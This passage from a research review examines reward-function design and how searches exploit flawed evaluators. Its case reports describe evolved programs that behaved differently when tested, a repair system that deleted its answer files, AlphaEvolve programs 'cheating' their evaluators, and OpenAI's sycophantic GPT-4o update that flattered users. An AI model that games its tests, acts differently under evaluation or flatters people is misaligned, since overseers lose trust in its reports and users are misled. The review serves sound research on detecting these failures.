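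Lee and colleagues built RDA, a system that changes the evaluator. A model that can interpret video splits the instruction into steps and scores each policy on every step. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the model's written diagnosis to revise it. On the package task, RDA's policy reached the target every time within the first two rounds, but the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso, and alignment was only 0.30. The model's diagnosis was that the reward for moving forward had outweighed the reward for using both hands. GPT-5 then multiplied the forward reward by the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less, so the humanoid earned nothing for moving forward unless it pushed with both hands. Over the five rounds, alignment rose to 0.68.

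This failure differs from the ones listed in Eureka's prompt. The reward had no inactive terms and F was at its maximum, so the training statistics gave little reason to change the reward. A search guided only by success cannot distinguish pushing the package from throwing it, since both put it on the target.

Other faults are hard to fix even though the evaluator can see them. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the humanoid from trying to throw it. RDA did not resolve this conflict between an earlier step and a later one.

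Across all four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for alignment against Eureka's 0.47, but 0.42 for success against Eureka's 0.52. The alignment gain calls for some caution because RDA selects with one OpenAI model that takes video as input and Lee and colleagues graded it with another, and the two models may share the same errors. The success test depends on neither model, and it gives no sign that RDA is better on these tasks.

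### Letting the language model define success

People supplied the fitness functions for Eureka and DrEureka. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, in which the language model supplies the fitness function too. LEARN-Opt starts from a plain-language description of the robot and the goal. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, proposes a performance measure, writes a program that computes the measure from recordings of the robot, and writes another that ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt does this three times, and the three resulting analyzers vote on the winner of each round.

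The experiment tested LEARN-Opt on five simulated tasks, with ten searches per task and 40 candidates per search. Eureka ran with the same number of candidates but used metrics the researchers had written by hand to guide its search. The researchers then graded the winners from both systems with those metrics. Because the metrics had already guided Eureka's search, they were an independent check only on LEARN-Opt.

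On average, the winners from both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten winners beat the default at balancing a pole, making a four-legged "ant" run, and opening a cabinet. On the other two tasks, a quadcopter and a humanoid, Eureka's best was slightly ahead, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

LEARN-Opt's winners scored about as well as Eureka's on the hand-written metrics, or better, which suggests that using LEARN-Opt's evaluators or those metrics would mostly identify the same candidates as good. But both could miss the same flaws. The hand-written metric for the ant and the humanoid is average forward speed, and a robot could score well on it while running with its hip on the ground.

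The experiment did reveal some selection for luck. Every training run during a search used the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in training. The researchers retrained each winner with that seed and with four new ones. For the quadcopter and the cabinet, some rewards did much better with the original seed, so part of their success came from that seed. Their original scores would mislead a designer who wants to reuse the reward, though one who needs only a single good policy can keep the one already trained.

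The results for the best of ten are probably a little too high for a related reason. The researchers picked each system's best reward by its average over the four new seeds and reported that same average as its result, so the new seeds were held out from the original searches but not from this choice. Picking the best of ten this way also requires a hand-written metric, which LEARN-Opt is meant to make unnecessary. Someone without one would have to choose among the ten some other way, and the average winner was worse than the default.

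### The missing experiment

None of these studies plots the true goal against the number of candidates for an evaluator with a known blind spot. Lee and colleagues come nearest. They varied how many rewards RDA tried in each of its five rounds and averaged the results over two tasks, delivering the package and plugging in a charger:

| Candidates per round | Candidates in total | Alignment | Success |
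|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

More search improved both measures at every step, which is evidence against the idea that a larger search over rewards generally makes results worse. The success figures are especially useful because RDA did not select on them directly. But RDA's evaluator observes the robot's behavior, so it can detect when a policy throws the package. The table therefore shows the effect of more search only when the evaluator covers most of the goal, and only up to 40 candidates, a tenth of what Eureka tried per task. The same table for plain Eureka would show the effect when the evaluator covers less.

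Producing it would not take many new searches. Suppose a team has M independently written rewards, has trained a policy on each, and has measured both F and the true goal U for all of them. They rank the candidates by F, with k = 1 for the best. In a smaller search that draws N of the M at random, candidate k wins if it is drawn and the other N − 1 all come from the M − k candidates ranked below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the expected true value of the winner is

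E[U of winner] = Σₖ Uₖ · C(M − k, N − 1) / C(M, N)

For example, the four rewards for the walking robot scored 30, 60, 80 and 90 on video, and their true values were 10, 65, 85 and 35, respectively.

| Candidates tried (N) | Winner's expected F | Winner's expected U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 81.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 35.0 |

Here the true value peaks at two candidates. A similar table for a real system would show whether its evaluator has a turning point within the range people search.

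The first rounds of Eureka's five runs contain 80 independently written rewards for each task, enough for a curve of this kind. The formula doesn't apply to later rounds, because they build on earlier winners. For those, a team could save the best policy after each round and measure its true value, which means measuring 25 policies per task over five runs. The team would need to repeat the search several times, because a single search can end well or badly by chance.

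Measuring U takes the most work. For a humanoid, people could rate videos shot from several angles. For a four-legged robot, a second simulator with different physics could screen out policies that would damage the motors, and the rest could run on the track. For plain Eureka, *DrEureka* reports the real-world speed of only the final winner, 0.0 metres per second, which gives a single point at the far end of the curve.

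## Studies of people designing reward functions

People wrote the fitness functions or prompts for most of the searches that language models ran, and in everyday practice they also write the reward functions. One person seldom tries more than a handful of candidate reward functions, so studies of designers at work involve little search pressure. These studies are most useful for showing how flawed rewards get into a search and why designers keep them.

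### Thirty practitioners and one hour

Booth and colleagues followed up their computer experiments with a study of 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, who designed rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Seventeen were doctoral students, and most of the others were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while working. After each training run, participants could watch the agent and see a graph of the true measure, the number of steps without hunger.

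The participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues then computed the best possible policy under each submitted reward and compared it, on the true measure, with the best policy under a plain reward for eating. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions led to equally good policies, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in some layouts.

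One participant submitted this reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The participant had reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The reward values follow that ranking, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

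For example, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in this participant's grid, and that drinking on every step keeps thirst away. An agent that stays at the water gets a reward of 0.3 per step. If it sets out for the food, there is a 61% chance that thirst will return before it arrives. Even if it arrives without getting thirsty, it receives less reward than it would by staying at the water. It gets 2.7 on the way there and, on average, 8.65 during ten steps of eating, the last of which leaves it thirsty. It then loses 9 walking back and gets 0.3 for the next drink. The total is 2.65 over 29 steps, compared with 8.7 for 29 steps of drinking.

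In 83% of the sessions, Booth and colleagues heard designers reason by rating how good it is to be in each state. This overlooks that a learner adds up rewards over time, a point only 30% of participants mentioned. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that state. It failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Nearly all participants added rewards like this as hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the reward for eating alone.

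An agent that never eats scores zero on the graph, but designers could still miss the flaw in these rewards because each training run placed the food and water in new random corners, and only a third of the possible placements are diagonal. A designer who trained the final reward once had a two-in-three chance of never seeing it in a diagonal layout. A flawed reward can also look fine because the learner hasn't yet found the best policy under it. In both cases the graph was accurate and more runs would have helped, so these failures come from too little testing rather than from a search exploiting its evaluator.

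Many participants also discarded a reward that would have worked better with some algorithm. Booth and colleagues took the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts, and trained agents again on every reward they had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger, out of a million, under at least one algorithm. In one case the discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one 1,031. The test is strict, because a typical participant had discarded three rewards, so the final one had to hold up in about nine comparisons across the three algorithms. It also ignored the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen. The result is therefore better evidence that how well a reward works depends on the learner than that people choose badly among their own candidates.

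Designers rely heavily on watching their agents to judge a reward function. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error. To judge their latest reward, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance measure, and only 2 scored example trajectories. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Trial and error of this kind removes only the loopholes that designers notice.

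### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions that this process produces. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars, and studied 10 of them in detail with help from the researchers who wrote them. They also devised eight checks for reward functions, of which the first four identify definite problems and the last four give only warnings.

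| Check | A reward fails if it or its designers… | Published rewards that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | reward a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | rank a worse drive above a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | accept more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
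| Learnable loopholes | pay for bad behaviour that agents then learn | No glaring cases, one subtle one |
| Missing outcomes | ignore something important, such as passengers' comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant outcomes | count the same outcome twice, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | tune the reward until agents perform well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | leave out details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

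To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher total. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily this happens. If a car gets 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash, driving four stretches and then crashing totals 3, while staying parked totals 0.

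The check on risk tolerance asks how often a car may crash before the reward prefers that it not drive at all. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

and G is the total reward for a trip. Take the values from another example in Knox's slides, with 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Then p is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, this reward approves of any car that covers more than 55 kilometres per crash. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

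Designers might avoid a heavy crash penalty because it can teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. Also, one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

All eight teams that described their design process had revised the reward until the car drove satisfactorily. Each team therefore selected a reward that made one learner drive well in one simulator. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked can survive this selection, because the flaw stays hidden as long as the learner can earn even more by finishing the trip. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error also explains the lack of glaring loopholes, since designers would have noticed them. Their review has no comparison group of rewards designed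 another way, so it can't show that trial and error caused the flaws they found.

Applying the checks takes judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. It suggests programs that generate critical traffic scenarios as a starting point for automatic checks. Muslimani and colleagues' alignment score expresses the check on preference order as a number, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tests the score as an aid for people tuning a reward by hand in the game Lunar Lander. But adjusting a reward to raise this score is itself a search, with the score as the evaluator.

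### Human judgement as the score

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) searches for reward functions using human judgments as the score, because a formula may omit what people care about. It covers three simulated tasks: driving a car, running as a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each of seven generations. Ten volunteers per generation each watched 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and picked the better one in each pair. They also ticked boxes to show what was good or bad, and GPT-4 received this feedback before it altered or combined the reward functions.

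The Elo system from chess turned the volunteers' choices into fitness. Every reward starts at 1500. If reward A has rating a and reward B has rating b, the system expects A to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

and after each comparison it adds to A's rating 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and this expectation. A win between equals is worth 16 points. A 1600-rated reward that loses to a 1400-rated one drops by about 24.

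A fresh group of volunteers' ratings gave the final driving policy a score of 1575 and a human driver 1586, which means the human would win only about 52% of comparisons. A policy trained on an expert's reward scored 1397. Hazra and colleagues also ran a version of their search that used a hand-written fitness formula instead of human feedback. The search guided by people scored higher on that formula in all three tasks, although only the automatic version had selected for it. The best scores rose over the generations and levelled off by about the fifth. This is evidence that more search helped, at least up to 112 candidates, but there were only two runs per task and the written comments may explain much of the improvement.

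The fresh volunteers were a held-out group, but they watched the same kind of short video as the earlier ones, so both groups could miss the same flaws. A car that crashes once every ten minutes would look safe in most 40-second clips. Hazra and colleagues also used the winning driving reward to retrain the car in a town with busier traffic. There the car lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all of them. The hand-written formula still gave the car 0.68 and the human 0.75. The formula seems to average over the steps driven, in which case one collision in a 135-step drive lowers the score by little more than 0.01. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the car sometimes failed to detect oncoming traffic. The other rewards tested there did even worse, so this result shows a flaw in the formula more than a mistake by the volunteers.

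*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a clearer case of a problem that people can't see on video. In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, a reward found by search trained a robot to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's main formula, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The paper also compares two people's ratings of task completion with the benchmarks' scores. The correlation was 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like pressing buttons, but 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. A low correlation doesn't prove that the people were wrong, because the HumanoidBench formulas reward strange movements. In Assistax, however, success depends partly on contact force, which video doesn't show.

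The most direct evidence that harder search finds such gaps comes from planning under a fixed objective. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes robots that compare many possible plans using a score learned from preferences. As the planner favoured the top-scoring plans more strongly, true performance fell on every task but one. When the planner used the true score instead, performance usually held steady or improved. The score learned from 300 human judgements failed fastest. In one task the robot pulled at the air in front of a handle without touching it, much like OpenAI's hand that only appeared to hold an object. However, the planner searched over plans, not reward functions. The flaws may also come from fitting a model to only 300 judgements rather than from the judgements themselves.

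Human preferences can also be less firm than a ranking suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preference labels used to train a reward model, then used the model to select the best of several outputs. As the number of outputs grew, the model's scores for the selected outputs kept rising, but those outputs were no better than random ones. An outer search that relied on such a model would likewise show rising scores without any real improvement.

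### Treating the chosen reward as evidence

Since designers make mistakes, a robot could treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea. Its central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments where they test them. If R is the chosen reward, R* the true one and M the test environment, the assumption is

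P(R | R*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[R*(ξ)])

where ξ is what a robot does in M when it follows R. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks at random. At β = 1, a reward whose behaviour is truly worth 10 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one whose behaviour is worth 8.

The robot knows R and wants to infer R*, so it applies Bayes' rule:

P(R* | R, M) ∝ P(R*) · exp(β · E[R*(ξ)]) / Z(R*)

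Z(R*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have chosen. Without it, a candidate for R* that gave high values to all behaviour would look well supported whichever reward the designer chose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test environment has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it, and a robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive through some. The inference prevents this because changing the reward for lava would have changed nothing in Alice's tests, so her choice of reward function is equally likely whether she considers lava terrible, harmless or wonderful. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava.

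The robot then has to act on that uncertainty. In an example with invented numbers, each square subtracts 1 from the reward, and each lava square also adds −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The direct route covers six squares, two of them lava, and the detour covers ten.

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 | −26 |
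| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximizes the average of the rewards it considers plausible still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among those rewards, and it takes the detour. In their simplest simulations, this reliably kept robots out of the lava. It worked less well when the robot relied on a program trained to recognize only dirt, grass and the target. The inference then used only behaviour planned on terrain the program had already labelled, which made it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain.

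Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything new, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation in complex worlds. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment. Its method then combines these rewards as evidence about one goal.

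Booth and colleagues say their study supports inverse reward design, because many of their participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. But five of the 30 submitted rewards failed even in the easy layouts, where the method would treat them as good evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of human error is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes, such as rating states one at a time.

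For a search with a blind spot, the assumption about the designer is a more serious problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer approximately solves the reward design problem, as judged by the true reward. The engineer with the walking robots optimized for her video score instead. If she chose reward D, a robot using this inference would conclude that a dragged leg is probably acceptable, since she had tested D and kept it. Trying more candidates would seem to justify a higher β, which would make the robot give her mistaken choice more weight. Inverse reward design protects against situations that the designer never tested, but not against flaws that were present in the tests and that she couldn't see.

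### Starting from the objectives

Another approach is to choose the reward before training any policy. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this. The designer lists aims and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". Each basic aim is then assigned a measurable quantity, such as trip duration in seconds. Next, an algorithm uses a causal map to select a cheap set of measurements that doesn't count the same outcome twice. Finally, the designer answers questions about hypothetical trips, and the answers set the weights.

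The last step halves the range of possible values with each answer. Suppose a minute of travel time is worth between $0 and $1 to the designer. She compares a trip with one that is 20 minutes longer and $10 cheaper. If she prefers the faster trip, a minute is worth more than $0.50 to her, and the next question tests $0.75. Ten answers narrow the value to about a tenth of a cent. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

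Nobody compares trained policies in this procedure, so a video that makes a policy look better than it is cannot influence the choice of reward. However, Shi and Knox report no experiments, and they assume that the causes and effects are known. Their method never repeats a question, so a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights. The measurements can also miss what they are meant to detect. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a stand-in for collisions, but it would barely change if a car slowly nudged a cyclist. They recommend using measurements so varied that a policy could score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. A designer who trains a policy, dislikes the result and changes the measurements is again working by trial and error. In an earlier review, Knox and colleagues accept such revisions when the behaviour has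 taught the designer something new about the goal, but not when they merely help the agent score better.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, wants reward function design to become a research field. He points out that textbooks on reinforcement learning devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and hundreds of pages to maximizing it. He also warns that a penalty for misbehaviour is in practice a penalty for getting caught, which is the problem of blind spots again. He suggests studying the innate drives that lead people, at least sometimes, to feel compassion and follow norms, and using those drives as a starting point for AI rewards.

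Some neuroscientists dispute the premise that the brain runs on reinforcement learning. One objected that the term suggests that reward comes from the environment and that the brain maximizes a discounted sum of it. Byrnes replies that the brain's methods would count as reinforcement learning under the broader definition psychologists have long used. A reader asked how the proposal relates to work on inferring goals from people's behaviour, which is closely related to inverse reward design. Byrnes doubts those methods would suit the powerful, brain-like systems that concern him, partly because such a system would learn its own model of the world, in which nothing is labelled as a human or a human value.

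## Case reports from digital evolution, program search and a chatbot update

Knox and colleagues suspected that trial and error had removed the glaring loopholes from published driving rewards, but the papers they reviewed seldom describe the versions that designers discarded. Researchers in *digital evolution*, who breed programs or simulated creatures much as Niekum bred reward functions, have described some of the objectives they discarded. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the field, several of which follow a fitness function through two or three revisions.

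### Creatures and programs that beat the score

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it also produced tall, motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then switched to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy "head". Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, high into the air. Falling over lowers the centre of gravity, so this trick would have earned little under the first fitness function and became rewarding because of Krcah's correction.

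GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants and favouring those that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and that variant and others then received perfect scores. The researchers eventually got working repairs by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours.

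Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, timed the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Selection alone had produced behaviour that changed under test, one of the conditions for adversarial Goodhart. Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy faster. Ofria succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and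 deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first results put every atom at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

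In all four cases, a program or creature evolved to exploit a fixed fitness function. These functions selected behaviour directly, so they served as objectives, and the exploits arose in inner optimization. The boat in Coast Runners is the same kind of case, because nobody had picked the game's scoring rule by comparing trained boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat, by circling, scored 20% higher on average than human players.

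The stories show that such exploits happen and how they work, but not how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They believe that surprises are common in the field, but leave measuring their frequency to future surveys. Like the collection, a survey would miss any exploits that nobody noticed.

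### What patching removes and what it leaves

In these stories, the researchers did the outer search themselves between runs. They wrote a fitness function, ran the evolution, and rewrote the function if the result looked wrong. The candidates were the successive versions of the function, and the evaluator was the researcher's own judgement. Because this kind of patching stops when the result looks right, it seems bound to remove only the exploits that people can see.

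That argument is correct about where patching stops, but patching also removes real flaws. Suppose, as an invented example, that five exploits score higher than the intended behaviour, and that evolution always finds the highest-scoring behaviour. Each patch removes one exploit and creates no new ones. The researcher patches every visible exploit, so they reach the intended behaviour only if all five are visible. Otherwise they end up with a hidden exploit, because it outscores the intended behaviour and nobody patches it. If each exploit has an independent chance h of being hidden, patching succeeds with probability (1 − h)⁵.

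| Chance that an exploit is hidden (h) | Patching ends in the intended behaviour | Patching ends in a hidden exploit | Hidden exploit if the researcher gives up at the first visible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 59% | 41% | 10% |
| 25% | 24% | 76% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | 50% |

A researcher who never patches can't succeed here, because the first result is always an exploit. But patching makes the researcher more likely to accept a hidden exploit, whereas giving up after a visible failure does no harm. At h = 10%, patching is better than giving up unless a hidden exploit does more than about twice as much harm as the intended behaviour does good. At h = 2%, the threshold rises to about twelve times as much harm as good.

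Real patches can do worse or better than this. Krcah's patch created a new exploit. Ofria's last patch blocked a whole class of exploits, because it used how fast programs replicated over generations instead of how they behaved in a single test. A patch like that can remove tricks that nobody has noticed.

The value of h also depends on who examines the results. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions. The maps scored very well on a standard geological criterion, which delighted the team. An expert in seismic data then saw that they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that no geologist would accept.

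Exploits are easier to notice when the score is implausibly good. Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, which made him suspicious of the simulator. The controllers were creating forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. If the same bug had improved the score by only 5%, it would probably have been mistaken for a real improvement.

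People can also mistake a good solution for an exploit. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program to forward the right input signal, but the program seemed to have too few rules to do this. His team suspected a bug and tested it on every possible case, and it was right every time. If they had set a minimum number of rules, they would have rejected a correct solution.

### Mathematicians who rewrite their evaluators

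Patching is now routine in a newer kind of program search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly edits a program, and a user-supplied evaluation function scores each version. AlphaEvolve can't alter the evaluation function during a run, but the user can rewrite it before the next one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments.

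Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One user reported a program that defined its own type of list and changed what the list's "length" meant, so an evaluator that read the length could get a false value. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Before each run, a language model checked the setup for known kinds of reward hack. This caught many common ones, but new ones still appeared. Users therefore tended to start with a short run, look at the results, and restart with a modified setup. They mostly judged pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced, because the programs themselves could be more than 1,000 lines long.

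Many of the 2,300 experiments were not patches. Some users changed the score to give partial credit, because the original gave the search no measure of progress. Others worked out what they wanted only after seeing the results of what they had asked for. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking". It is another argument for patching, because revising the measure can also improve the user's understanding of the goal. The interviews are good evidence that people revise evaluators repeatedly and that exploits are one of the reasons. But the researchers don't report how many experiments involved an exploit, and interviews could not reveal exploits that no user noticed. The researchers also work for the company that built AlphaEvolve.

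Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was evaluators that checked a condition at only some points. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, the search can produce a function that dips below zero between two of them. A user looking at a graph could easily miss a narrow dip, but an attempt to prove the function positive would fail, so a proof is a much stronger held-out test than a video of a robot. For some of their constructions, Georgiev and colleagues had a second AI system write a proof, and in one case a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

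Gergely Bérczi, whose papers Bäuerle and colleagues list among the study's results, recorded one such series of revisions in detail. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) studies a simplified version of a process that smooths out the sharp points of a geometric shape in steps. Bérczi was looking for a *ranking function*, which assigns a list of numbers to each stage of the process. If the ranking keeps falling and can't fall forever, the process must end. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments and revised the scoring and the test cases between them.

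In the first few runs, some ranking functions relied on signals that change with time, such as the number of components created so far. A function can turn such a count into a steadily falling rank without measuring whether the shape is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the inputs and had the evaluator check that identical inputs gave identical outputs. Later versions deliberately included related counts, because genuine methods for smoothing shapes also keep track of earlier steps. Deciding what counted as an exploit therefore took mathematical judgement.

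After more revisions, AlphaEvolve found a ranking function with no violations on any of 71 test cases. Bérczi then used the language model GPT-5.2 Pro to look for counterexamples, and it found one outside the test set. Bérczi added this case and others to bring the total to 100. About four hours into the next run, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on any of them. This function may also have undiscovered counterexamples, and Bérczi only conjectures that it works more widely.

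*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) reports about ten experiments on each of three further problems. Several short runs worked better than one long run, partly because they gave more chances to close loopholes. Bérczi warns that "changing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment". The harness is the evaluation code, so scores from before and after a patch are not directly comparable. The answers to these problems should not depend on how the parts of a graph or grid are labelled, so the evaluators typically scored a program on several randomly relabelled copies of each case and used the lowest or nearly the lowest score. Like Ofria's last patch, this works against a class of exploits, including ones nobody has seen.

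### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains and tests its updates. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first account "relatively thin", and Willison (2025) welcomed the second as much more thorough.

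OpenAI trains the model on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one update. The April update changed the use of customer feedback, memory and newer data, among other changes. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

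Some invented numbers show how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals rates the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

If both are added at 20% each, the difference becomes

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

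and training now favours flattery. Testing each signal separately would not have revealed this. OpenAI names only one new reward signal, however, so the other changes may have contributed in some different way.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and these users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Expert testers who talked to the model did not specifically report sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the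 good results and released the model because users had responded well.

This is a case of outer search, unlike the evolved creatures. OpenAI judged a mix of rewards by the model it produced, and kept the mix because the model did well on measures that could not detect sycophancy. The A/B test was an especially weak check on the new signal because it included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are much the same measure as the signal itself, even though the people giving them may have been new. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether it earns them by helping people or by flattering them.

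The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a weekend of general use covered far more conversations than the small test had.

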